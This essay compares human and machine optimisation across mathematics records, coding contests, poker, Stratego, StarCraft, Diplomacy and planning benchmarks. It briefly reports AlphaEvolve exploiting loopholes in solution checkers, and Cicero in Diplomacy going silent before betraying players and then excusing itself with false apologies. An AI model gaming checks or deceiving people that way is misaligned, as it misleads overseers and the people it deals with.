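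*Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* measured how long people took to solve problems with 10 to 120 points. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of points, while the number of possible tours grew from 181,440 to a number with 197 digits. So people can't be comparing more than a tiny fraction of the tours. They seem to divide the points into clusters and then join the clusters. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025), participants grouped the points of each problem and also drew a tour through them. The tour followed the grouping perfectly in 52 per cent of trials.

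People do much better than simple rules. One such rule, always going to the nearest unvisited point, gives tours about 25 per cent longer than the shortest possible on large random problems. With twenty points, a group of people finds tours so close to the shortest that no machine could do far better on length, though a machine can be thousands of times faster. There is probably more room for improvement on larger problems, because people spend about the same time on each point while the number of possible tours grows rapidly.

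Dots on a page also suit human eyesight. A real dispatcher must deal with driving times that depend on the hour, one-way streets and customers who are only in before noon, so she can't see a good route at a glance. The experiments don't measure how much an optimiser could improve on her routes, and the improvement could well exceed 8 per cent.

### AlphaEvolve

For many problems in mathematics, the best known solution is simply the best that anyone has found so far. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system that looks for better ones by writing computer programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a group that includes the mathematician Terence Tao, explain how it works:

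1. The user supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that gives every proposed solution a score.
2. A language model takes some of the better programs and writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores what it produces.
4. The programs with the highest scores become the starting point for the next round.

In the mode the group used most, each program is itself a search method. It gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution found so far, and it can test millions of candidates in that time. Queries to a language model are slow and use a lot of computation, but one query can produce a search method that then takes little computation to run. Early in a run, the successful programs tend to search widely. Later ones make small, specialised refinements.

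In the May 2025 paper, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of roughly fifty mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported their failures too. It again matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several, but in some it fell short of what people had already found.

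Many of the improvements were small. In a simple version of one problem, we draw two numbers independently from a probability distribution on an interval of length ½ and add them. The goal is to choose the distribution that makes the peak of the sum's probability density as low as possible. The sum lies in an interval of length 1, so the peak can't be lower than 1. If all numbers in the original interval are equally likely, the peak is 2. A better distribution lowers it to π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured was optimal. Numerical searches then lowered it to 1.50992.

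AlphaEvolve beat that value, at a cost of a few dollars when it used a cheap language model. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems had lowered the peak to 1.5028609 by May 2026, about half a per cent below the earlier record. The best proven lower bound that Georgiev and colleagues cite is 1.28, so the peak might still come down by another 15 per cent, or hardly at all.

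Bianchi and colleagues run EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems and can read each other's attempts. They list eleven problems on which the agents beat the previous best result, which in most cases was AlphaEvolve's. On eight of them, the score improved by less than a quarter of one per cent. For packing 21 circles into a rectangle, the improvement was about one part in twenty million. Such small improvements could mean either that the solutions are already close to the best possible, or that all the systems are stuck near a mediocre solution that only a new idea could improve.

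Georgiev and colleagues would not expect AlphaEvolve to supply that idea. They found that it was best at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it was probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. It also exploited loopholes in how solutions were checked. For instance, if an evaluator checked a condition only at sample points, it might find a "solution" that broke the condition everywhere else.

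The results also depend on the people who use the system. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a set with a certain property in a grid of q² points while leaving out as many points as possible. Without hints, it left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, which is far more when q is large. They didn't tell it how, but it eventually found several ways to do so.

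AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. So the results compare earlier mathematicians with mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, and only partly with AlphaEvolve alone. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, describes experts who spent many months learning to steer it towards valid solutions.

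Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own operations. The company says that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovers 0.7 per cent of its computing capacity on average, and that faster code for multiplying matrices cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent. A saving of 0.7 per cent is worth a lot to a company of that size, but it doesn't make the new rule far better than the old one.

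### The kissing number in eleven dimensions

The kissing number is the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed the three-dimensional case in 1694, and Newton's answer of 12 turned out to be correct. The problem extends to any number of dimensions, where a ball's position is given by that many coordinates, but mathematicians know the exact answer only for dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

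In other dimensions, mathematicians have a lower bound on the kissing number, from the best arrangement found so far, and a proven upper bound. The proofs of the upper bounds use inequalities that the angles between the balls must satisfy in every valid arrangement, so they cover arrangements that nobody has seen. *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024) includes a table of both bounds, which Cohn and Li have since updated. These rows come from it.

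| Dimension | Best arrangement found | Proven maximum | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 240 | 0% |
| 10 | 510 | 553 | 8% |
| 11 | 604 | 868 | 44% |
| 17 | 5,730 | 10,978 | 92% |
| 24 | 196,560 | 196,560 | 0% |

In eleven dimensions, the record stood at 582 balls for about forty years. The mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in 2022, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 593 in 2025. In 2026, agents on EinsteinArena reached 594 and then 604.

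Bianchi and colleagues describe how several agents improved an arrangement of 594 balls in which some balls still overlapped slightly. One agent replaced the official score with a smoother one that was easier to optimise, and the remaining error fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then found that most of the numbers describing the angles between balls were very close to whole numbers, and rounding them gave an arrangement with no overlap. The same method led fairly easily to 600 balls, but no further. All the arrangements from 594 to 600 shared a core of 496 balls. This led to a search of a larger family of highly regular arrangements, which produced the arrangement with 604.

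Together, the AI systems have raised Ganzhinov's 592 in eleven dimensions by 2 per cent, to 604. The proven upper bound is another 44 per cent higher, but nobody knows how much of that gap better arrangements could close. Part of the gap probably exists because the bound is too high. In five dimensions, for example, the proven upper bound is 44, but mathematicians conjecture that the best known arrangement, with 40 balls, is optimal. The kissing number in eleven dimensions could be 604, in which case the AI systems have already found an optimal arrangement, or it could be 800.

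The age of a record is poor evidence that it is close to the best possible. *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) reports that mathematicians widely believed the records in an older table of kissing numbers to be the true values, until new and sometimes surprising arrangements beat some of them. Cohn and Li, for example, beat the records for dimensions 17 to 21, which dated from 1967. Many of the positions in the 1967 arrangements are lists of coordinates with an even number of minus signs. Cohn and Li used an odd number instead, which kept the same number of balls but left holes large enough for more. This raised the five records by between 3 and 12 per cent, and the proof doesn't depend on any computer calculation.

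So for 57 years the records were at least several per cent below what was possible, and two people improved them with one simple idea. AI systems have since raised the records in many more dimensions, but by less. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, used a system of AI agents to set records in nineteen dimensions between 25 and 55. The largest increase was 1 per cent, and in two dimensions the record rose by only one ball. By November, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) had beaten seven of the nineteen records.

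The comparison puts AI systems at some disadvantage, since many of the records they started from were recent. But so far AI systems in this field have mostly made small improvements quickly, and none has found far better arrangements than mathematicians do.

### Programming contests and training code

Mathematical records compare a machine with decades of human work, while in a contest both sides get the same new problem and the same amount of time.

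The Japanese website AtCoder runs heuristic contests, in which each contestant writes a program for a problem too hard to solve exactly, such as planning routes or production. The program with the best answers wins. About a dozen of the world's best contestants meet each year in its World Tour Finals. In 2025 OpenAI, which sponsored the event, entered a model that worked on its own for ten hours under the same rules as the human contestants, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

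The model led for most of the contest, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* gives final scores of about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for the model, a lead of 9.5 per cent. The model beat all the other finalists. Nobody can tell from these scores how far either was from the best possible result, because there is no tight proven limit for this kind of problem.

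In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI came first among 804 participants in a four-hour AtCoder contest, using about 1,300 dollars of computing. The problem was to schedule machines that build other machines. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that the agent used a method the organisers hadn't anticipated, which valued machines that were not yet running as if they already were. It adds that the agent had placed between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests and that its overall rating matched only about 66th place among active users, which makes the win weaker evidence than the headline suggests.

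The 2026 finals were less close. The heuristic contest lasted two days, and the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people. OpenAI's entry "completely demolished" them, Dębiak said in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* states that the final ranking uses new test cases, which guards against solutions tuned to the visible ones. In the algorithm division, where programs have to compute exact answers, OpenAI's system solved all five problems. According to Understanding AI, none of the twelve human finalists solved two of the five. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* adds that observers rated two of the problems exceptionally difficult.

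The margin in the heuristic contest is hard to measure. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the score. If he is right, the machine was far better within the time allowed, but people could have matched its solution with more time. A company that can spend a month on its production plan would therefore gain less from such a machine than a company that has to replan every night.

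Anthropic has reported a larger difference on a task from its own work, in which an AI system has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In June 2026 the company said that its best system achieved a speed-up of about 52 times, and that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic chose the task, ran the test and supplied the human figure, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

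The size of the difference depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or as time saved. If the original code takes 52 minutes, the person's version takes 13 minutes and the machine's takes one. The machine's code is thirteen times as fast as the person's, but the person's version saves 39 of the 51 minutes that the machine's saves. Both speed-ups also depend on how inefficient the original code was. The person worked for a day at most, so the comparison doesn't show what a team of specialists would achieve in a month. Still, the factor of thirteen would matter to someone who trains models all year, and it is much larger than any improvement in the mathematical records above.

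### Weak baselines

Either humans or computers can look superior when compared with a weak opponent. In the computer game Quantum Moves, the player moves a laser beam to pick up a single atom and carry it to a target. The atom sloshes like water in a bowl, and the aim is to deliver it quickly with little sloshing. *Exploring the quantum speed limit with computer games* (Sørensen et al., *Nature*, 2016) reported that players had succeeded where purely numerical optimisation failed. Human intuition appeared to have beaten computers on a hard optimisation problem.

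The physicist Dries Sels then tried the same task with a very simple algorithm that alters the beam's path one point at a time and keeps the changes that help. In 2018 he reported that it beat the players by a wide margin. Allan Grønlund confirmed this in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (2019), and Sørensen and colleagues retracted their paper in 2020. The original result showed only that players could beat one numerical method that did badly on this task.

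In the dispute over Google's chip layouts, critics suspect the opposite error. The placement of a chip's large blocks, such as blocks of memory, affects its speed and power consumption. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a program that had learned to place these blocks by trial and error. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who needed months. Google used some of the layouts in its own AI chips.

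Engineers normally use software to place blocks, so the program's success against people doesn't show whether it beats the software that was already available. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method as well as they could for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). In most of their tests it lost to a commercial tool and to simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the test was unfair because the critics had skipped the practice on earlier chips that improves the program, used far less computing power and stopped the training too early.

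Both sides have a point. A learning system tested without its training is a weak opponent too, but the original comparison with engineers used proprietary Google chips, so outsiders can't repeat it. *Nature* looked into the paper and let it stand. The chips show that the layouts are good enough for production, but it is still disputed whether they are better than what the best engineers would achieve with the best existing software.

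The largest gain among Bianchi and colleagues' eleven records is a milder case. It is an 8 per cent improvement on a problem connected with the prime number theorem, where the agents scored 0.99490 against AlphaEvolve's 0.92129. They present all eleven results as better than any earlier human or AI solution, but elsewhere in the paper they say they chose this problem because people already had substantially better solutions than AI systems did.

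An optimality gap compares a solution with the best possible one, so it doesn't depend on the choice of opponent. When the best solution is unknown, researchers can sometimes construct problems whose best solution they know. In 2003 Chang, Cong and Xie built artificial chips around a layout they knew had the shortest possible wiring, then tested leading placement programs on them. The programs' layouts used far more wiring than necessary. Comparing the programs only with each other had not revealed this.

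## Planning with hidden information, long horizons and other players

A dispatcher bidding for a three-year delivery contract has to name a price without knowing her rival's costs, and months may pass before she finds out whether the price was too low. Meanwhile, she has to decide about vans, drivers and routes all at once, and her rival will take her bid into account next time. Packing balls around a central ball involves none of these difficulties. Chess has an opponent who adapts, but both players see the whole board and move one piece at a time.

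Hidden information also changes what counts as a good decision. In chess, the best move leads to the best position, but in poker, the value of a large bet depends on what the player would have done with other cards. If she bets large only with strong cards, her opponents learn to fold and she wins little, so she has to make the same bet with some weak cards. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how changing the frequency of one decision changes the value of many others. A good strategy therefore gives each possible move a probability, and nobody can judge it one move at a time.

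It isn't obvious whether games with hidden cards leave more or less headroom above human play than chess does. People find the probabilities hard to work out, which suggests more headroom. But the best possible performance is also lower, because no player can see the hidden cards.

### Regret and exploitability

Many poker programs find their probabilities by minimising regret. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. After each round, the player calculates the regret for each move, which is the score the move would have earned minus the actual score. The player adds up each move's regrets over all rounds so far and chooses the next move with probabilities proportional to the totals, treating negative totals as zero.

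Suppose the player starts with rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better. In the next round the player therefore chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

| Round | Player's move | Opponent's move | Total regret for rock, paper, scissors | Next probabilities for rock, paper, scissors |
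|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | scissors | rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | paper | scissors | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

After three losses, the player chooses each move with equal probability. The next round will change these probabilities again. But if both players use the method, each player's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and their probabilities, averaged over all rounds, approach one third for each move. Choosing each move with probability one third is the game's Nash equilibrium: when both players do it, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

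Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from being unbeatable:

exploitability = value of the game − expected score against the most damaging opponent,

where the value of the game is the average score when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, is vulnerable to an opponent who always plays paper. That opponent wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties a quarter, so the exploitability is 1/4 point per round.

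Like an optimality gap, exploitability doesn't depend on which opponents are available, but it also doesn't measure how much a strategy wins from weak players. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, yet it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

### Poker

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and shares up to five others with the opponents. Heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player version with fixed bet sizes, has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. At each one, the player knows their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far, but not the opponent's cards. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2015 article in *Science*, describes a program that kept a separate set of regrets for each decision point. The program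 updated all of them 1,579 times, which took 200 computers 68.5 days.

The resulting strategy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. One mbb is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. Someone who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand on average, and professionals are often said to aim to win about 50 from a weaker opponent. Bowling and colleagues call the game essentially solved because a person who played the ideal counter-strategy against Cepheus for seventy years, at 200 hands an hour and twelve hours a day, would still have an advantage too small to distinguish from luck.

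Visitors to a website then played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus and lost an average of 170 mbb per hand. To find the strongest of them without mistaking luck for skill, the researchers ranked 821 frequent players on half of their hands and measured their losses on the other half. The best fifth lost 87 mbb per hand.

Those players weren't necessarily professionals, and for professionals there is only an indirect estimate. An earlier program, Polaris, narrowly beat professionals in 2008, and Cepheus wins about 22 mbb per hand from that version of Polaris. If professionals would have lost to Cepheus at about the same rate, their distance from perfect play was smaller than the advantage they seek over weaker opponents. This estimate is rough, because results against one opponent don't always carry over to another, but it suggests that the best human players of limit hold'em have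 modest room to improve.

Polaris's exploitability was 235 mbb per hand, more than ten times what it loses to Cepheus. So a program can match the best people while having large weaknesses that they never find. A program can also become more exploitable yet lose less to Cepheus, as another program, Hyperborean, did between its 2008 and 2009 versions, when its exploitability rose from 267 to 441 mbb per hand.

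We can also use Cepheus to check human theories of poker. Most experts thought the dealer should raise rather than just match the forced bet, and they were right, since Cepheus almost never just matches it. But some strong players made the last permitted raise of the first betting round with many different hands, while Cepheus hardly ever makes that raise as the dealer, even with two aces. Most people also fold too often when the dealer raises.

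The game is far larger when the bet size is not fixed. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four leading specialists and won by 147 mbb per hand. Every evening the professionals received a log of the cards Libratus had held that day, including those it would normally have kept hidden. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which Brown says people realised the game had a much higher skill ceiling than they had thought.

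Libratus often bet many times the amount already in the pot. Top players had mostly avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, but Brown reports that they have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. The margin of 147 is therefore Libratus's lead over the professionals of 2017. Today's players train with programs and have probably closed part of that gap.

The evidence from poker with more players is weaker. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit hold'em against five professionals at a time. It won by 48 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, with a standard error of 25, so the true margin could be close to zero or twice as large. An equilibrium strategy also gives no guarantee against losing on average with six players, because two opponents who change their play at the same time can harm a third player. Nobody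 has measured how far Pluribus is from the best possible play.

### Stratego and opponents with time to adapt

In Stratego each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A player sees where the opposing pieces stand but not what they are. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible pairs of private cards in hold'em, so the poker methods of the time required too much computation.

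*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a Stratego program trained by self-play. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest Stratego site, which placed it third in the rankings there. It played at expert level but was not clearly better than the best humans.

In 2025 a much cheaper program, Ataraxos, did better. Sokota and colleagues trained it for a few thousand dollars. Before each move, it generates likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out its possible moves under each guess, and shifts probability towards the moves that do well. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. At the 2025 world championship, attendees who played it won 2 of 40 games.

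If draws count as half, Ataraxos scored 85 per cent against Niemeijer. That corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, far less than the 800 or so in chess. But good Stratego requires a lot of random choice, and strong players lose to weaker ones more often than in chess. Even a perfect player might not score much above 85 per cent, so the smaller lead doesn't imply that people play Stratego better than chess.

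The match also tested whether a person could adapt to the program. Niemeijer had three weeks for the twenty games, earned extra money for every win and draw, and knew that Ataraxos would not adjust to him. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer still found no weakness he could reliably exploit. Similarly, the professionals lost to Libratus despite having daily logs.

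Twenty games is a small sample, though, and finding the weakness in the Go program KataGo took a computer search over far more. Calculating Ataraxos's exploitability would settle whether it has a similar weakness. But Perolat and colleagues say that even estimating an ideal counter-strategy is computationally intractable in Stratego, so the game has no equivalent of the result for limit hold'em.

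### Better decisions or faster hands

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, in which players build an economy and command armies without taking turns. They control hundreds of units, see only the parts of the map near their own forces, and make thousands of choices in about ten minutes. A machine that clicked fast enough could win even with poor plans.

DeepMind therefore limited the version of AlphaStar that it tested in 2019. AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map as people do, and could take at most 22 distinct actions every five seconds, according to Packt's *DeepMind AI's AlphaStar achieves Grandmaster level in StarCraft II with 99.8% efficiency*. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the final version played 30 games with each of the three races (the sides a player can choose) and reached ratings above 99.8 per cent of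 ranked players. It still couldn't beat the very best players, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, so the result doesn't show that an optimiser can outplay the best people.

AlphaStar evidently needed speed, but more speed didn't replace planning. In tests between programs, lowering the cap on its actions made it much weaker, but raising the cap also made it weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster versions may have practised fine control of their units at the expense of varied strategies.

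The ranked games were anonymous, so opponents couldn't prepare for AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues say they did not measure how it would cope with repeated play. An earlier version had beaten the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. In a later exhibition game, he beat a new version by repeatedly landing a few units in its base, which made its whole army turn back each time. The new version had to control the game's camera and had trained for less time, so his experience against the earlier version was only one possible reason he won.

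Dota 2 pits two teams of five against each other, with each player controlling one hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none in April 2019. It then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games in an online event, OpenAI Arena. But both sides had to choose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI Five read exact positions and health from the game's software while people had to look at a screen. Precise timing may explain part of the system's success.

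A few dozen teams did beat OpenAI Five online. Players had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's earlier one-against-one program in 2017, soon after it beat professionals. One trick was to lure the game's computer-controlled soldiers into a long chase, to which the program had no good response. As with KataGo, these wins show only that the programs did not play as well as possible.

The online game Generals.io separates speed from decisions more cleanly, because every player gets one action per half-second turn. Players expand across a grid and try to capture the opponent's hidden base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that was trained for seven days on four graphics processors and then played on the public site for two months. It won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games. Over a slightly longer period, it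 won 189 games and lost 67 against the player whom the community considers the best ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against another top player.

These are clear wins, but the leads correspond to only about 180 and 100 Elo points. The margin against the best player held up over 256 games, even though the program did not learn during the two months and its opponents could study replays of its games. But half a second gives the program ample time to choose a good move and a person very little. Testing a slower version would show how much of the lead comes from better plans rather than faster decisions. The turn-based results from poker and Stratego are better evidence of that.

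Language models have recently begun to play StarCraft II. In *JEV-Star* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 makes plans that a fast controller carries out. Together they won all four completed games against built-in opponents that don't cheat, including two at the hardest such level, while the controller alone reached its 20-minute limit without a win. This suggests that the plans mattered, but the built-in opponents are far weaker than the people AlphaStar faced.

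### Diplomacy

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their orders at once. Nobody can win without help, and promises aren't binding. This makes the game closer to business or politics than poker is.

Meta tested its program Diplodocus on the version of Diplomacy without messages, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people of varying skill. Two variants scored higher on average than every person who played more than two games. For the full game, Meta built Cicero, which combines a language model with a planner. In 40 anonymous online games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero played well, but this result doesn't show that it is better than the best human negotiators.

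Cicero's advantage may have come mainly from better strategy rather than negotiation, as an analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) concluded. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites that analysis. Arguably, Cicero's most effective messaging habit was one described by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on it: it stopped writing to players it was about to betray. He said it sometimes apologised afterwards for having missed their message, an excuse that usually worked once on each player.

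Zijlstra's account of Diplodocus, in Dharna and colleagues, gives better evidence that experts had room to improve. Experienced players defend their home territory because they need it to build new units. Playing England, Diplodocus once gave up its entire homeland, expanded elsewhere, later retook it and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra adopted some of its ideas and matched its results for a long time in one tournament. He suspects that experts would raise their average score by also copying its riskier openings, but he dislikes the idea of ruining a game he could have played safely. So some of the gap came from people preferring consistent results to a higher average, which isn't a mistake.

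More recent work doesn't include a stronger comparison with humans. For example, *DipLLM* (2025) tests a language model in Diplomacy without messages, but only against other programs.

### Planning benchmarks

Standard planning benchmarks have no opponents or hidden information, but they still require planning over long horizons. Each task fully specifies the problem, including the conditions and effects of every action. In one family of tasks, the planner must restack blocks in a new order, and in another it must deliver packages by truck. A program can check every step of a proposed plan.

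Programs called classical planners have solved such tasks for decades, while early language models failed at almost all of them. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared planners and language models on 360 newly generated tasks from eight families. It also tested them with every name replaced by a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner but removes a language model's clues that the task is about trucks or blocks. Its latest results include Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026.

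| Program | Type | Tasks solved with ordinary names | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA | classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | language model | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | language model | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | language model | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | language model | 157 | 93 |
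| GPT-4.1 | language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | language model | 0 | 0 |

Random names hurt the weaker models most. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the disguised task from its structure, so it may have relied on examples from its training. But in the four families it never recognised, it lost only seven tasks in total. Models can also sometimes undo the disguise. In one test in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini solved 60 per cent of tasks with disguised names and 98 per cent after being asked to translate the names back.

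Long plans are difficult because one wrong step invalidates the whole plan. If a model got each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a 200-step plan would succeed 13 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure would be 82 per cent. Several models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729. The models did best on tasks where the same pattern of actions repeats. In the Rovers family, which has less repetition, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 tasks and LAMA solved 34.

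These scores count any valid plan, however long. In block-stacking problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks, which works but can waste many moves. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan. Classical planners also run on one processor core, often within seconds, while the language models need large clusters of chips.

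The comparison has no human baseline, so it doesn't directly measure how much better than humans an optimiser could be. Few people could write a thousand-step plan without a mistake, but anyone who needed one would use planning software. The results matter more for the single-system claim. A general language model now solves about as many of these tasks as programs designed only for planning, and it can also read a request in ordinary language. But every task came with a complete list of facts and actions, whereas a dispatcher has to work these out herself.

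### How far ahead people plan

Chess is too complicated for exact measurements of how many moves ahead a person looks. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted each person's moves with a model that scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row and looks further ahead along the most promising moves. The model also predicted how long people took to move and where on the board they looked.

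Better players planned further ahead, in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app, and they reconstructed positions more accurately from memory. So practice extends the depth of human planning, and part of the difference in skill comes from search, which a machine can extend much further. The benefit to a machine depends on the task. In a game with hidden cards or seven negotiating players, looking ten moves ahead helps little if the machine wrongly predicts what the other players will do.

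In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway and colleagues (2022) tested whether people plan well, given that planning takes effort. Participants chose a route through a network of locations and could click on a location to see what it was worth. Their clicks showed which locations they considered, in what order, and when they stopped. The researchers calculated the best strategy for weighing the value of a better route against the effort of planning it. People's planning was broadly consistent with this strategy and changed when the task changed, but it also departed from the strategy in systematic ways.

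Near-optimal human planning can still leave large headroom wherever extra search keeps improving the plan, because the standard of comparison takes into account the time and effort people spend thinking. A dispatcher who needs a minute to consider another route, and expects this to save half a minute of driving, is right to stop searching. A computer that needs a thousandth of a second should continue, and it may end up with a much better route even though she made no mistake in how she used her time.

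## Prediction and persuasion: limits set by chaos and by people

Searching for longer than a person would helps a computer only if it can tell where each option leads. In chess it can, because the rules determine the position after every move. In other tasks, more calculation may not help. Chaotic systems such as pinball are unpredictable, and nobody can predict exactly how people will respond to an offer or an argument. If these limits hold people and machines to about the same level, machines have little room to outperform people on tasks that depend on such predictions.

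### How far ahead anyone can predict a pinball

AI Impacts calculates the limit for a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of 5 cm between them. The ball moves without friction, and the player wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two balls that approach the same disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart.

1. The disk is curved, so the balls hit it where its surface faces in slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of at least d ÷ 2 cm, in radians.
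2. Reflection doubles the difference, so the two paths now diverge at an angle of at least 2d ÷ 2 cm.
3. The next disk is at least 5 cm away. By then the balls are at least 5 × 2d ÷ 2 = 5d apart.

An error in the ball's position therefore grows about fivefold with every bounce, and after N bounces it is 5ᴺ × d. Once it reaches the disk's radius r, the prediction is useless, because a ball that should hit the middle of the disk might miss it altogether. Setting 5ᴺ × d equal to r gives

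N = ln(r ÷ d) ÷ ln 5.

With an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the size of an atom, N is ln(200,000,000) ÷ ln 5, or 11.9. So nobody can predict more than about twelve bounces. Finer instruments wouldn't help much, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

Someone who measures the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict 3.3 bounces. Atomic precision is a million times finer but adds only 8.6 bounces (ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln 5). *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes such returns as logarithmic and gives the weather as another example. More than about ten days ahead, detailed simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less well than historical averages for the same place.

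A machine could still predict better than people within the limits set by chaos. People can't predict eight bounces by eye, but a machine with a very good camera perhaps could. Heninger and Johnson add that the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not, and that a machine might be better than people at finding them.

### Reaching a goal without a long prediction

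Some people are much better at pinball than others, although none of them can predict the ball's path through twelve bounces. AI Impacts explains that professionals keep the ball mostly in the predictable parts of the table by catching it with the flippers and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers.

Frequent correction also reduces the need for prediction. If a player could measure the ball to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce, the error would grow to half a millimetre before the next measurement replaced it. The player would need to predict only one bounce at a time. Engineers can keep a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system, upright by rapidly vibrating its pivot. Sensitivity to small changes can even help someone who can intervene, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect.

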